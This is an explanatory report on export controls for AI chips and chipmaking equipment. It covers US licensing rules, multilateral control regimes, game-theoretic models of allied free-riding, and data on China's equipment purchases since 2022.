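# Multilateral export controls on AI technology: membership, compliance and coordination

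## What export controls are and which AI goods they cover

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Governments have long applied such rules to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, chemicals and computers. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence, and to the machines that make those chips, chiefly to keep both from China. No country makes these goods alone. An American company may design a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes on Dutch and Japanese machines and combines with Korean memory. American rules therefore work only if a few other governments apply similar ones, and no treaty obliges them to. Governments coordinate through voluntary groups called control regimes,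 and outside those groups through private deals and considerable American pressure.

### One shipment, from exporter to buyer

If the American chip designer Nvidia wants to ship H200 AI processors to a data-centre company in Shanghai, its export staff first check the control list, the technical list of items that need a licence. The American version, the Commerce Control List, describes goods by measurable properties rather than brand. For AI chips the main property is total processing performance, which is peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip works on. The H200 scores high enough to need a licence for China, so Nvidia applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports.

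Until the start of 2026, the bureau reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial, which in practice meant refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and that total shipments of the model to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples from the shipment before it is exported. Chips made in Taiwan would therefore have to go to America first, where they would presumably owe a 25% import tariff, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License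 Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

Licensing officers also check the buyer against the Entity List, which names foreign companies, people and institutions that Washington judges to be acting against US security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need a licence to send anyone on the list items under US jurisdiction. A listing does not automatically cover a company's affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule in September 2025 that would have changed this, but then suspended it, and the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. For the H200, officers also check who will use the chips remotely, because a data centre can rent them out over the internet. The application must name any remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran or five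 other places, and describe how the data centre will screen its customers.

If a distributor in Malaysia buys the chips and sells them on to Shanghai, the second sale is a re-export, the sending of an imported controlled item on to another country, and it needs its own American licence. Re-exports to China still face a presumption of denial, because the easier review of January 2026 does not cover them. If the distributor skips the licence, this is diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported item to a forbidden buyer or country. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers that risk high enough in some places to require a licence for the original export too. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required one since November 19, 2026 for advanced AI chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a company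 with American headquarters and the exporter files the required reports. A Chinese firm also cannot avoid the licence requirement by buying through a foreign subsidiary. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of May 31, 2026, which confirmed that the requirement applies to companies with Chinese parents wherever they operate.

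Under the foreign direct product rule, American law can govern a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan and sells to a Malaysian company. The rule applies US licensing to some foreign-made goods because their makers used US technology or software, or equipment that itself came from US technology. A December 2024 version covered certain foreign chipmaking machines if they contained any American-origin chip, and it counted any chip made with American machines as American, which includes practically every chip in the world.

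A catch-all control, also called an end-use control, requires a licence for an item because of what the buyer will do with it, even if the item is on no list or the destination would normally need no licence. Governments first used catch-alls against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The November 2026 rule applies the same idea to computing power. An exporter who knows that AI chips will go into a data centre serving Chinese-headquartered companies needs a licence, wherever the data centre is, once the service passes a certain threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives that threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance. About 570 chips just under the 21,000 limit would reach it, which is a small number for AI training.

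### Who makes what

Chip design is largely American. Gartner (2026) found that in 2025 Nvidia became the first company to sell more than $100 billion of semiconductors in a year. Total sales of AI processors passed $200 billion that year, according to Gartner figures reported in Evertiq's *Global semiconductor revenue grew 21% in 2025, Nvida leads the market* (2026).

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures Nvidia's chips. It makes over 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a March 2025 comparison by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Parallel's *Semiconductors Market Research Report* quotes the research firm TrendForce as giving TSMC 70.4% of all contract chipmaking revenue in the last quarter of 2025. TSMC's lead in the most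 advanced chips is under some pressure. Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest "2-nanometre" generation to market in early 2026, months before TSMC's were due, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). This changes less for export controls than one might think, because the challengers are American and South Korean.

AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Sales of this memory exceeded $30 billion in 2025, or 23% of the market for DRAM, the standard type of working memory. South Korea has roughly half of the world's DRAM capacity, and its two big producers, Samsung and SK Hynix, had chip revenues of $73 billion and $61 billion in 2025.

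All of these factories depend on chipmaking equipment, the machines that make, test and package semiconductors. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns, and it relies on optics from Carl Zeiss in Germany. Even the large Korean memory chipmakers have to buy from ASML. Garg (2026) reports in *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply* that SK Hynix plans to spend about $8 billion on ASML's EUV machines by the end of 2027. Japanese and American companies are also major suppliers of older lithography machines and of equipment for the many other steps, such as etching and inspection.

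The governments that matter for these controls are the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and, for some components, Germany. How many of them have to act depends on the product. The Dutch government can keep EUV machines out of China almost alone, because only a Dutch company sells them. But if Washington blocks an American etching tool and a Japanese company offers something comparable, the Chinese factory changes supplier and the control mainly costs an American firm a sale. American officials understood this from the start. One told Reuters in October 2022 that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, also concludes from the supply chain that the United States cannot slow China much without the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment.

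### CoCom and the four present regimes

During the Cold War, Western governments used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from communist states. They agreed to set it up in late 1949, and it operated until March 31, 1994, when it had 17 members: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Turkey and twelve countries of western Europe. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes CoCom as an organisation without a treaty or charter, with a staff of about 30 in an annex of the American embassy in Paris.

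CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 member countries. It deals with conventional weapons and dual-use goods, so it is the regime that would naturally cover chips and chipmaking equipment. Members meet in Vienna, usually once a year, and agree on common control lists by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block an addition. Each government implements the lists through its own laws and decides for itself whether to license a particular sale. Unlike CoCom, the arrangement has no named adversary, and its founding document rules out controls against any particular state or group of states.

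The other three regimes deal with weapons of mass destruction. Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 nuclear test. It covers nuclear material, reactors and related equipment, along with dual-use goods that could help build a bomb. China belongs to this group but to none of the other regimes. The Missile Technology Control Regime dates from 1987 and covers rockets, cruise missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, as well as the parts and know-how for them. Its members must also have catch-all controls for unlisted items that may end up in a missile programme. The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, and covers chemicals, biological agents and production equipment that could be used for chemical or biological warfare.

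The four regimes rest on political commitments rather than treaties with penalties. If a government licenses a sale the other members would have refused, they can complain, but they cannot take it to court or fine it. Taiwan, the most important chip manufacturer, is not officially a member of any regime but copies their lists into its own law.

### What the United States controls, and what its allies could control

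Most American controls on AI goods lie outside these regimes. On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, along with support by Americans for advanced chip production there. Nvidia responded with slightly slower chips for Chinese customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the limits to cover them. In December 2024 the Bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, added new foreign direct product rules, and put 140 more companies on the Entity List. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for AI chips almost worldwide and for the trained parameters of some AI models. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally repealed it in November 2026. Controls have generally tightened, with the H200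 decision of January 2026 as the main exception.

The allies have far fewer legal tools. The table follows a CSIS comparison, which describes the law as of March 2025.

| Legal power | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Control items that no regime has listed | Yes | Yes for the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and Taiwan; South Korea gained a limited power in August 2024. The EU as a body cannot |
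| Bar named buyers | Entity List | Narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; EU countries have to use sanctions |
| Catch-all controls | Weapons of mass destruction, military uses, advanced chipmaking in China | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses; in the EU also cyber-surveillance |
| Restrict services by citizens and firms | Includes support for advanced chipmaking in China | At most weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
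| Apply controls to one whole country | Yes | Only Taiwan, in part |
| Reach foreign-made goods | Foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent |

At least one of CSIS's findings is now out of date. It found that no ally had publicly placed end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies, but in June 2025 Taiwan's trade authority added Huawei and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to its list of restricted buyers.

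Gaps in a government's legal powers can weaken its export controls. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms moved production to their Korean subsidiaries, which Japanese law did not reach, and a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites found that trade continued from there. A foreign direct product rule could have stopped that. The EU can oblige member states to require a licence for goods on the common list, but a national government can still approve every application. German officials told CSIS that they can single out a country only through sanctions, which need the agreement of every EU government.

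Law explains only part of the gap, however. All of these allies except South Korea already had the power to list advanced chips and chipmaking equipment before 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands restricted some equipment in 2023 under existing statutes, including a Japanese law from 1949. CSIS concludes that willingness to act and the capacity to enforce also matter. Willingness is probably the harder of the two to secure, since a parliament can pass a missing law in a year or two, but the lost sales recur every year.

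## Why suppliers are tempted to sell when others do not

When one government stops sales to a target (the country or buyer to which governments want to deny an item), other suppliers can backfill, meaning they can sell the target what it has lost. The more strictly other countries hold back, the more a backfiller can earn, because the buyer has fewer other suppliers. Meanwhile, every country that fears the target gains from denial, even if it gave up no sales itself. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) calls this free-riding, the standard term for enjoying a public good without contributing to it.

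### The choice in a single round

Suppose two countries make comparable chipmaking machines. Each government places a value of D on fully denying the machines to a target country, and its firms earn S if they sell there. If only one country sells, its firms earn a further G by filling the orders the other turns down. Assume for now that one seller is enough to end denial altogether, and that S is 5 and G is 4, in arbitrary units chosen for illustration. In reality S can be large. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an estimate that export restrictions would reduce Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in a single quarter.

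| A country's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival sells |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | D | 0 |
| It sells | S + G = 9 | S = 5 |

A country that values denial at 6 does better by selling, whatever its rival does, and so does a country that values it at 3. Two countries that both value denial at 6 face a prisoner's dilemma, because both sell and get 5, although each would have got 6 if neither had sold.

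Other governments can change the sum by punishing a sale or by rewarding restraint. Let P be the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the size of the penalty. Let T be a benefit that the country loses if it sells, such as easier licensing or a lower tariff. Holding back is then worth D + T and selling is worth S + G − P, so restraint pays if

D + P + T ≥ S + G.

The right-hand side is 9, so without any penalty or benefit, the country with D = 6 falls 3 short and the country with D = 3 falls 6 short. A preference worth 6 closes the larger gap, and so does a penalty of 20 with a 30% chance of detection. If the chance of detection is only 10%, the penalty has to be 60, and an ally may well doubt that anyone would impose it.

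An incentive just large enough to close the gap may not secure restraint. With a preference worth 3, the country with D = 6 will hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. If it expects the rival to sell, denial is lost anyway, and it gets 3 by holding back and 5 by selling. The same two countries could therefore both hold back or both sell, depending on what each expects the other to do. The incentive must be worth at least 5 for holding back to be the better choice whatever the rival does.

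### When the choice comes up every year

Suppliers face this choice again and again, so they can punish a breach later. Suppose each country holds back as long as everyone else has, and all of them sell for good after any breach. The discount factor, δ, is what a payoff of 1 next year is worth today. Permanent restraint is then worth D / (1 − δ). A breach earns S + G this year and S in every later year, which comes to S + G + δS / (1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that restraint pays if

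D ≥ S + G − δG, or δ ≥ (S + G − D) / G.

For D = 6, this country holds back if its discount factor δ is at least 0.75. Few governments discount the future by a quarter every year, but δ must also account for the chance that the arrangement collapses for some other reason, such as an election. A minister who discounts by 5% a year and sees a 20% chance of collapse each year has an effective discount factor of 0.76, just above the 0.75 threshold.

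For D = 3 the formula gives 1.5, and no discount factor can exceed 1, so this country never holds back on these terms. Patience does not help because collapse would not punish the country, which earns 5 a year if everyone sells and only 3 from denial. In general, the threat of collapse can restrain only members for whom D is greater than S. The others need a benefit from outside the arrangement, though repetition reduces the size of the benefit they need. At a discount factor of 0.75, a preference worth 3 a year is enough for the country with D = 3, compared with 6 in a single round, provided that it permanently loses the preference when it sells.

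The threat to sell for good is weakened by the harm it would do to the countries that carry it out. A country with D = 12 would lose 7 a year by letting the controls collapse, so it has good reason to forgive a breach, and the others know this. Nordhaus makes the same objection to agreements that dissolve completely after one violation and concludes that such threats can support cooperation only among a few countries.

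### What makes restraint easier or harder

The temptation to sell grows with the number of suppliers, because each additional supplier that holds back leaves more customers for a backfiller. With four suppliers instead of two, a country that sells alone could take customers from three restrained rivals. If it gains 4 from each, G rises to 12 and the required discount factor for D = 6 rises from 0.75 to about 0.92. Nordhaus reaches a similar result for climate policy by another route. In his simplest model, ten countries of equal size, each acting alone, set a carbon price at a tenth of the efficient level. When identical countries can form coalitions without outside penalties, only groups of two or three are stable, however many countries there are. This result is bleak for climate policy, but by the same reasoning export controls on AI hardware look more promising, because many steps in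 chipmaking need only two or three governments.

This advantage disappears if the target can get a comparable item from a supplier outside the controls, a situation known as foreign availability. D then falls for every member while S stays the same. In the example, if D falls from 6 to 4, no threat of collapse can deter the country. American exporters complained of foreign availability during the Cold War. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* argued that US firms no longer had a monopoly on powerful computers or numerically controlled machine tools, so attempts to stop their spread were increasingly futile.

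The target country can also learn to make the restricted goods itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites an October 2024 CSIS analysis which found that Chinese firms were designing American parts out of their products, and that this could make controls less effective as a long-term barrier. An ally that expects China to manage without its machines in five years has less reason to refuse sales now, because refusing would constrain China only until then.

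Slow detection raises the reward for cheating because the seller collects S + G for longer. If the others need two years instead of one to notice, the country with D = 6 must have a discount factor of about 0.87, and if they need three years, about 0.91. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives an example from trade law. The United States imposed steel tariffs in 2002, and the World Trade Organization found them illegal. The threat of European Union retaliation led Washington to withdraw them in December 2003, shortly before the retaliation was due to begin. Barrett suspects that the tariffs were attractive because of the long wait between a violation and any retaliation.

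Retaliation by the target has the opposite effect, because it makes restraint less attractive. If China responds to a country's controls by cutting off minerals or boycotting its firms, the cost is subtracted from D. For the country with D = 6, retaliation that costs more than 1 a year makes permanent restraint worse than a free-for-all. A target that wants to break up a coalition should therefore press the member closest to abandoning restraint. Mastanduno's *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988) notes a similar fear in Norway, Denmark and Belgium, which were exposed to a Soviet attack and were especially wary of the strategic risks of economic warfare.

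### If one seller does not end denial

In the reasoning so far, a single seller is enough to end denial completely. That is about right for a machine that only two or three firms make, if the one that keeps selling has spare capacity. It is less accurate for AI chips, because quantity matters. A buyer who gets 50,000 processors instead of a million can still train models, but fewer and smaller ones. Most cases probably lie in between. Denial in these cases is what *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) calls a "weaker-link" good, meaning that the smallest contributions have the greatest effect on the total, though larger ones still count.

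The temptation to sell is stronger when one country's sales only partly undo the denial. Suppose half of D survives when one country sells. The country with D = 6 can then sell, backfill and keep half the benefit of its rival's restraint, for a total of 12. Selling now yields 6 more than holding back, rather than 3 more, so the country needs a discount factor of at least about 0.86 to keep holding back. If denial survives because the seller has little spare capacity, G will be smaller too. With a G of 1, the gap returns to 3 and the minimum discount factor to 0.75.

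But a breach no longer has to end every supplier's controls. If a leader has D = 12, the ally has D = 6 and G is back at 4, the ally sells whatever the leader does. The leader then gets 6 (half of 12) by holding back alone and 5 by selling, so it keeps its controls. The ally ends up with 12 and the leader with 6. Americans describe roughly this outcome when they complain about allied toolmakers, and it is also a reason Washington might keep its controls even if allies never match them.

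### Why the most worried country pays most

Economists explained this lopsided result for military alliances long before anyone controlled AI chips. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked why large NATO members spent a bigger share of their income on defence than small ones. They treated deterrence as a public good, since an ally cannot easily be shut out of its benefits and protecting one more country costs little. In their example, Big Atlantis would buy more defence than Little Atlantis if each were alone. Once they are allied, Big Atlantis buys as much as before, and Little Atlantis buys nothing because it already has more defence than it would have bought for itself. Free defence also makes Little Atlantis richer, which softens the result but does not reverse it. The alliance as a whole has too little defence, because each member ignores the benefit to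 the others.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on 1964 figures for 14 NATO members. The rank correlation between national income and the share of it spent on defence was 0.49, which is statistically significant but far from perfect. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%, as the theory predicts, but Portugal, one of the poorest members, spent 7.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser use Portugal, which was then fighting to keep Angola, to show that members contribute more when their forces also serve a purely national purpose. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993) surveys the later work that built this idea into a "joint product" model.

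Export controls can also give a country benefits of its own, beyond the security it shares with its allies. A government that keeps advanced machines out of China may also be protecting its own chipmakers from a future competitor, and Taiwan has a more immediate reason than most to worry about Chinese military power. Allies are likely to be most dependable in controlling the items for which these national motives are strong.

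Export controls differ from defence in that a leader cannot compensate for its allies by doing more itself. The United States can buy more tanks if Belgium buys too few, but it cannot offset Japan's sale of an etching tool by withholding two of its own. A leader that wants full denial therefore cannot make up for its allies' shortfalls, the way Big Atlantis does, and has to change their behaviour. Olson and Zeckhauser explain that this is hard because the large country loses more if the common effort fails, so small allies have little reason to believe a threat to abandon it.

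### Leaders, threats and promises

In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin argues that countries often join sanctions because another country has pressed them to, with persuasion, threats and promises. In *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (1993), she describes how one government, the "leading sender", organises the sanctions while others are tempted to free-ride on its efforts. The leader responds with issue linkage, using a threat or a side payment to tie their cooperation to something else they want. In the model above, the leader is supplying P or T from outside the controls.

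Linkage works only if the other governments believe the leader will follow through. Martin argues that a leader can convince them by accepting costs. If it has already imposed expensive sanctions on its own firms, or committed itself in an international organisation, backing down will embarrass it. In her data on 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945, costly measures were associated with high levels of cooperation.

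That evidence is only suggestive. Martin notes that the data include only sanctions that happened, so they omit cases where nobody took the lead and nothing came of it. Her estimates of how many countries join are also so uncertain that they are useful mainly as illustrations. And leaders may accept high costs when the threat is serious, which would have made allies more willing to join anyway.

Even so, the argument fits some well-known failures. In 1982, Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. American firms lobbied hard against the sanctions, and members of Congress introduced bills to end them. Martin takes this as a sign that Congress would not have supported a trade war with Europe, so the threat of one had little force.

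*Economic Containment* (1992), Michael Mastanduno's study of CoCom from 1949 to 1990, also puts leadership at the centre. He links the committee's decline after the 1960s to competition for exports and to "tactical linkage", the use of trade to bargain with Moscow. He links the effort to strengthen it in the 1980s to American leadership. The model suggests that a leader's own conduct matters so much because each member's choice depends partly on whether it expects someone else to sell, and it watches the leader for clues. Washington's decision in January 2026 to consider H200 sales to China case by case has probably made it harder to persuade the Dutch or Japanese government that restraint will last.

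Leaders can also ask members to forgo fewer sales. In 1954 the CoCom members cut their main embargo list from 270 items to 167, and *Trade as a strategic weapon* describes a tacit exchange in which American officials got better enforcement from the allies in return. A shorter list lowers S. If the remaining items are the ones that matter militarily, D hardly changes, and the threat of collapse can restrain some members that it could not restrain before. This may be the least appreciated option in current debates, where people tend to treat every addition to a list as a gain.

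A committee with a common control list may be enough when allies already want the same outcome and only need to be confident that the others will comply. Martin argues in *Interests, power, and multilateralism* that the usefulness of multilateral organisations depends on the kind of problem governments face, and that they suit coordination problems. They are less useful when a member gains by selling even if everyone else complies.

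### Making it costly to stay out

A country can also avoid the obligations of membership by never joining. While CoCom still existed, a panel of the US National Academies warned that one or more countries might find it profitable to stay outside a system of common controls and trade without restrictions. The panel thought members could prevent this only by strictly controlling their own exports to such a country.

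The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, uses almost the same device. It bans trade in these chemicals, and in products containing them, between parties and non-parties. Barrett argues that the threat of this ban changed countries' decisions about whether to join, and that the parties never had to carry it out. Countries believed the threat because the parties had their own reason to impose the ban, since production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the agreement. From 1990 the protocol also paid developing countries for the cost of complying, so it supplied both P and T. Contributions for these payments reached $2.27 billion by July 2007.

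An equivalent for chips would restrict exports of components, software or machines to countries that refuse to adopt comparable controls. The threat would be most believable against a country that re-exports AI chips to the target, because carrying it out would also protect the coalition's own controls. Blocking imports of unrelated goods from that country, such as cars or cheese, would mainly hurt the coalition's members and their reluctant partner.

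The ozone case was unusually favourable, however. DeSombre, in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls it "remarkably particular". Barrett himself notes that the companies making the harmful chemicals were also best placed to sell the replacements, so the agreement gave them a new market in place of the old one. A toolmaker that loses its Chinese customers gets nothing comparable. Barrett also warns that harsher threats are usually less believable, and that members facing tougher penalties may respond by promising less.

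Nordhaus tests a broader penalty, a uniform tariff that members of a "climate club" charge on all imports from outsiders. His model covers 15 regions and combines four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10%. With no tariff, no region joins at any of the carbon prices. In one example, all the other rich countries are already members and the carbon price is $25 a ton. The United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff, but would gain $44.1 billion a year if the tariff were 4%.

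Much of that gain comes from tariffs on outsiders, which an export-control coalition may not have. In the example, the United States makes $36.7 billion from the tariff on countries still outside, and this gain shrinks as more of them join. The model also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and Nordhaus proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation.

His results at high carbon prices are more useful for export controls. At $100 a ton, most countries would rather pay the tariff than join, because the cost of membership has risen while the penalty has not. The penalty is also small when there are few members, since an outsider can trade freely with everyone else. Tariff and licensing preferences are limited in the same way. A preference of a given size may persuade an ally to control a few advanced machines, but probably not to shut its largest exporter out of that company's largest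 market.

### Free-riding or honest disagreement

American officials have often described reluctant allies as free riders, and the allies have often replied that they see the threat differently. In the model, these are two distinct cases. The country with D = 6 would rather everyone held back than everyone sold. It sells because it cannot rely on the others to hold back and cannot resist the extra profit, but it would sign an agreement that a court could enforce. The country with D = 3 would refuse the same agreement because it prefers a world without controls. It is not a free rider, because it does not want the good that it supposedly enjoys at others' expense.

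During the Cold War, Western allies often disagreed on the merits of export controls. Mastanduno (1990), in *CoCom and American Export Control Policy*, finds that the United States and its European allies differed in their economic interest in trade with the East, but also in how useful they thought it was to restrict it. A National Academies study traces disputes between Washington and Bonn to fundamentally different approaches to relations with the East, dating almost from CoCom's beginnings. In 1962 and 1963, Britain and Italy refused to join an embargo on pipeline supplies to the Soviet Union, which made it ineffective. They may have suspected that it was partly meant to protect American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil.

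Views of the threat can also change quickly. *Trade as a strategic weapon* cites American documents from 1950 on how the Korean War affected European willingness to restrict trade. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory allows that allies, who usually do less when others do more, may stop doing so in an all-out war or a period of exceptional insecurity. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* says that American influence over CoCom rested partly on allies' trust in US security guarantees. If that trust weakens, an ally may value denial as much as before but doubt that following Washington is the way to achieve it.

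Experts disagree about the value of the controls, so it is hard to dismiss an ally's doubts as an excuse. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a January 2025 Brookings article arguing that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. A Dutch or Korean official who finds this convincing would estimate D as near zero or negative.

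In practice the two cases are hard to tell apart, because a free rider has good reason to pose as a sceptic. In the single-round example, a country that persuades Washington that its D is 3 can ask for a preference worth 6, when 3 would have been enough. A government's actions are better evidence of its motives than its statements. One that offers to restrict an item if its competitors do the same probably wants denial and fears being undercut, and better monitoring may be enough to persuade it to join. A government that turns down even reciprocal controls, and does not try to win the business that others give up, more likely doubts that the controls are worthwhile. Since monitoring will not change its mind, Washington would have to share intelligence that raises its estimate of the threat, shorten the control list, or compensate it.

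## Uneven controls on chipmaking equipment since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China at different times and to different degrees. This is the best-measured modern case of supplier countries imposing controls at different speeds, because five companies have 80–85% of the market and all five gave their sales figures to Congress. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results in its October 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*. The committee wants much tighter controls and did not verify the companies' figures, but its data include much more than the companies publish themselves.

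### The timetable

Washington had one important restriction in place before 2022. In July 2019 it persuaded the Dutch government to cancel ASML's licence to sell an EUV machine to SMIC, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (November 2024). The American rules of October 2022 went much further, and Washington imposed them alone after consulting its allies. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (Allen and Benson, 2023) calls them "a major diplomatic gamble". The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding in early 2023 and did not publish its terms.

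| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | United States | Limits on equipment, and on support by Americans, for advanced chip production in China |
| July 23, 2023 | Japan | Licences for listed advanced equipment |
| September 1, 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for the newer deep ultraviolet machines |
| October 17, 2023 | United States | Tighter limits on chips and equipment |
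| September 7, 2024 | Netherlands | Licences for older deep ultraviolet machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Limits on more foreign-made equipment, with 33 countries exempt, including Japan and the Netherlands |
| April 1, 2025 | Netherlands | Licences for some measuring and inspection equipment |

Japan's rules took effect more than nine months after the American ones, and the first Dutch rules almost eleven months after. Part of the delay was deliberate. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) explains that the minister announced the rules on March 8, published them on June 30 and brought them into force on September 1 to give companies time to adapt. This schedule gave Chinese buyers the same advance notice.

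The dispute since then has mostly concerned deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, the generation of lithography before EUV. These print through a thin layer of water to sharpen the pattern. Factories can make finer chips with them by printing one layer in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning. The first Dutch rules covered ASML's three newest immersion models but left out an older one, the NXT:1980i, which can also produce chips of the 7-nanometre generation, roughly the level of Huawei's AI processors.

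Accounts differ on how open this gap was. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* treats the older machines as effectively unlicensed until the Dutch extension of September 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes an earlier American licence requirement, though only for sales to a few advanced factories. The extension meant case-by-case decisions rather than a ban, according to the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). ASML called the change technical and expected no effect on its finances, according to The Jordan Times' *Dutch match US export curbs on semiconductor machines*. This suggests the extension mainly moved decisions from Washington to The Hague. The Dutch government's *Klever* (2025) likewise described the next extension, to measuring and inspection tools, as covering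 "a very limited number" of technologies.

By 2025 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan largely agreed on controls for machines useful only for advanced chips, which cannot go to China without a licence. They still differed on tools that both advanced and older production lines need. American firms need a licence to sell these tools to most of the Chinese companies on the US government's lists, while Dutch and Japanese firms usually do not.

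### What China bought in the meantime

China spent $38 billion with the five big toolmakers in 2024, up 66% from about $23 billion in 2022 and equal to 39% of their worldwide revenue. Broader counts are higher. SEAJ (2026), the Japanese equipment makers' association, puts all equipment sales in China at $49.6 billion in 2024 and $49.3 billion in 2025. Customs figures for imports are similar, though they differ slightly. TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025) gives $47.1 billion for 2024, including $14.3 billion from Japan. Silverado's *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* gives $51.1 billion for 2025, up 4%, which implies about $49 billion for 2024.

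In 2024 China provided as much as 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue and 36% of both ASML's and Applied Materials', according to Caixin Global's *US house panel urges tighter curbs on chip equipment exports to China* (2025). China's share of ASML's revenue fell to 29.1% in 2025, while its share at each of the three American firms remained above 30%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*. ASML expects about 20% for 2026, Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. China bought about as much equipment in 2025 as before, but worldwide sales grew by 15%, which SEMI (2026), the global industry association, attributes to advanced logic, memory and AI.

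ASML's unit sales show more clearly what happened as the rules changed. The table uses figures from the House Select Committee on the CCP to give the percentage of ASML's lithography machines that went to China.

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry (older and less precise) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for two of the newly restricted models fell to zero. Buyers evidently switched to the best machine they could still get. The gap in the controls was between models made by the same company, so buyers did not need a rival supplier.

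### Backfilling, stockpiling or ordinary demand

A rise in Dutch or Japanese sales after an American restriction may reflect backfilling, but at least three other things pushed sales up in the same years.

CSIS considers stockpiling the most likely reason that American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere. Washington had said it would update its controls every year, so Chinese factories bought early. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" the equipment they had. A month later, a Lam Research executive described "inventory stocking".

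The toolmakers gave Congress another explanation for the rise in China's share of sales. They said customers outside China cut their spending in 2023, which freed capacity to ship Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. Sales of dry lithography machines support this explanation. These machines are of little use for advanced chips and faced much less risk of new controls, yet China's share of their sales also rose, by 28 percentage points in two years. Its share of immersion machine sales rose by 44 points, and the 16-point difference may roughly indicate how much the expected controls added.

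China was also building many factories for ordinary chips, and much of the equipment it bought was probably for them rather than for stockpiling. Purchases stayed level in 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were 7% higher than a year earlier, according to TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Market Reaches Record $36.55 bn in Q1 2026*. If stockpiling had been the main cause, purchases should have dropped sharply once Chinese buyers had enough stock, though they may still be stocking up against the next round of controls.

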